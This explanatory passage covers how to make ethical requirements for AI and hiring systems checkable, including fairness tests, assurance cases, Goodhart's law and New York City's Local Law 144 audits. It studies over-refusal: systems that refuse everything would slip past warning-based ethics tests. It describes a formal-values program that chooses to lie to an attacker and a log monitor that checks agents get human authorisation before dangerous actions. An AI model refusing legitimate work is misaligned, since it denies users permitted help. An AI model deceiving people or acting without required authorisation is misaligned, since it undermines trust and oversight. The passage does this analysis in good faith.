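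VNVSPEC marks the user requirement as inconclusive until it has its own test, even if the technical requirement has passed. This is sensible, because an image can be sharp but too dark for a diagnosis.

Other features of VNVSPEC could mislead a team. Evidence never expires, so an old result can keep counting as a pass. The comparison report omits tests that go from "pass" to "inconclusive", for instance because someone skipped them. The ready-made connections to two popular machine-learning libraries record a pass by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria, so a project has to add its own check. VNVSPEC also reviews the wording of requirements, but not very well. When Arief and colleagues added "fast and user-friendly" to 36 requirements, it flagged only 17, all because of the word "and".

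The main trial applied VNVSPEC to its own 36 requirements. All 36 now have passing evidence, but the project's history contains no record of the checks blocking a faulty change. The trial therefore shows that the software can maintain the chain, but it doesn't show that the software catches failures in practice.

Repeated checks are most useful if the team logs the measured values as well as whether each check passed. One CSIRO participant wanted monitoring that could show when an organisation was compliant but approaching the threshold. In the loan example, quarterly gaps of 2.9, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8 points would all pass the 5-point limit, and a log that recorded only the passes would not show that the gap was growing.

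Frequent checks also produce false alarms. In the loan test, even a system with no true gap exceeds the limit about 1% of the time. If the lender ran the test every month, it would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The lender should repeat a failed test on fresh data before replacing the system, though it might pause automatic refusals in the meantime.

### Assurance cases

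For some aims, no single test is enough. An assurance case is a structured document that states a claim about a system, the argument for it and the evidence behind the argument. Engineers have long used safety cases, the best-known kind, for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. An assurance case for the loan system might begin like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The lender treats applicants fairly regardless of their ethnic group. |
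| Argument | Unfairness could enter through the data, the decisions or the appeals, and the lender has checked all three. |
| Evidence | The reviewer's record for each input, the latest test of approval rates, and a sample of appeals |
| Assumption | Current applicants resemble the past applicants in the test. |

The argument states why passing the three checks should add up to fair treatment, so a critic can look for gaps in it. For example, the lender might advertise its loans mainly in areas where few people from one group live. The lender could then pass all three checks while many people in that group never heard about the loans. After an update, the team can also use the document to see which claims relied on tests of the old model.

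Assurance cases suit wellbeing aims because they include domain assumptions. The grass-yield team could list its assumptions about farmers, soil and streams beside the forecast results, and say which ones it had evidence for.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which VNVSPEC can export. Software can check that every claim links to some evidence, but people have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. They may be too easily convinced, so an assurance case needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

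### Ethics tests, formal properties and instructions to agents

Three proposals from 2026 offer other ways to make ethical aims checkable, but only one of them checked how AI systems behave.

Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, tested real systems by changing a harmless request to include harmful content and checking whether the system warned the user or refused. In one case, ChatGPT 3.5 gave a piece of code a violent name without warning. When asked to put the same phrase in text that the code displays, it gave a warning but still complied. An image generator warned about one description of violence but not about a reworded version.

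Comparing similar requests partly avoids the problem of defining harm, because a tester can spot inconsistency without deciding exactly what the system should refuse. However, the five case studies used only a few prompts, some on old systems, so they give no failure rates. The method also counts a warning as the right result. Like a self-harm test, it therefore can't catch a system that refuses everything unless it includes some legitimate requests, such as one from a programmer building a filter for violent language.

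*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes expressing ethical values as properties that a program can check during an AI system's training and use. The paper demonstrates this with a small program that chooses between actions. Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. In one scenario, an attacker asks where someone is, and a true answer would endanger a life. The program compares the true and false answers at the highest priority on which they differ, which is protecting life, so it chooses the lie.

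The program follows its rules, but a person has already labelled the true answer as dangerous. The demonstration has no language model or other component that could recognise the danger from the attacker's words. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision. Each property is either violated or not, so the program would treat leaking one medical record and leaking a million as equally bad. The proposal checks whether a decision follows from stated values and labels, but it does not test how a real AI system behaves.

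A rule about the order of events might be easier to apply to a real system. One proposed rule is that an agent must get human authorisation before it takes a dangerous action. A monitor could check this from a log of the agent's actions without analysing the model, as long as someone had defined which actions are dangerous.

*Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (Treude, Baltes and Cheong, 2026) examines the instructions that developers write for AI coding agents, often in a file called AGENTS.md that the agent reads when it works on a project. The researchers searched for files with ethical content, inspected 25 projects and presented six examples. One file tells the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", which only records an intention. Another lists names such as John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, and tells the agent to look for different outcomes for people with the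 same qualifications but different names.

The list of names could be used in a test, but the researchers did not check whether any agent ran one or followed the other instructions. A team could turn the test into a requirement by submitting 200 CVs to the finished system under each name and setting a maximum difference in average scores.

### Goodhart's law

A team can test a requirement after every update and still move away from the aim behind it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

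That wording is too strong, since some targets work well for years. The danger is greatest when people can improve the measured result without advancing the aim, as when Facebook ranked posts by a score that rewarded angry comments.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose the loan system approves 90% of qualified applicants in one group and 84% in the other, a true gap of 6 points. In a test with 600 qualified applicants from the first group and 400 from the second, it would pass the 5-point limit by luck about a third of the time. If the lender built ten versions with the same true gap and tested each on a fresh sample, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one passed. The lender could then release that version in good faith, although it was no fairer than the other nine. A final test on data the lender had not used to choose the version would usually reveal the problem.

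Auditors can also deliberately pick the data or models that produce the most flattering figures. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier warnings about this practice, called "discrimination-hacking".

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

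For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city, and the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices among those.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave a tool's score the same weight as an interview could argue that it was exempt. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the score, so they can't tell a breach from an exemption. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

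About 96% of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with poor results may have kept them private. Developers may also have adjusted their tools to clear 0.8, which they have a strong incentive to do. Only this last possibility would be a clear case of Goodhart's law, and the published audits cannot show how often it happened.

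The studies give better evidence that the measure was weak from the start. For tools that score candidates, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. An invented example shows how much it can miss:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
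|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The tool gets a perfect ratio in the audit. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 44 reports covering 116 audits and found that, after allowing for applicants whose sex or race was unknown, the tools' selection ratios could often have fallen below four-fifths. For example, suppose an audit counts 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women as selected, a ratio of 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. It leaves out another 50 men (25 selected) and 50 women (15 selected) because they did not state their sex. With everyone included, the ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76.

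The rules left many decisions to the auditors. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they do not settle whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime.

Enforcement was also weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*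 reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could lead to more audits, but an employer could still comply with Local Law 144 by publishing its impact ratio, even if the ratio was very low. It would then have to worry about other laws against discrimination.

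### Correcting a flawed measure

A precise measure, even a flawed one, has an advantage over a vague aim because people can show what is wrong with it. New York first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to comparing the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi and colleagues constructed examples in which both versions underestimate bias, which they could not have done for an instruction to "hire fairly". Drechsler and Plump similarly point out that, with their priorities, two institutions that rank privacy differently can see exactly where they disagree.

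Criticism helps only if critics can get the evidence and someone has the power to change the measure. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the New York audits, partly because the city kept no public collection and some new audits had replaced old ones at the same web address. They recommend a central archive and a standard format.

Using several measures makes it harder to improve the score without improving the system. A hiring audit could report impact ratios at the median and at the employer's actual cut-off, along with the share of applicants whose data is missing. In the example above, the ratio at the cut-off would have exposed the problem. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks on governance and risk assessment. The employer should have to publish every result, because otherwise it could publish only the best one.

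The employer also needs an occasional check that measures the aim more directly. It could give trained reviewers a random sample of rejected applications, without the tool's scores, and ask which applicants were qualified. If the tool had rejected 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men while the impact ratio stayed at 0.9, the ratio would no longer be a good guide to fair treatment. Reviewing every application this way would cost too much, but the employer might be able to afford a sample once or twice a year.

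A scheduled review should cover the measure as well as the latest score. A supplier may replace the model between yearly audits, so an update should also trigger a new test. If the reviewers change the measure, the team should report the old one alongside the new one for a while, because a company could otherwise hide a decline by changing the formula.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but only if people know they have something to complain about. Enforcement in New York originally depended on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study in 2024. Few employers had posted notices, so many applicants probably did not know that a tool had screened them. An employer should tell each applicant about the tool and name a person who can reconsider the decision. It should not make fewer complaints a target, because the easiest way to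 reduce them is to make complaining harder.
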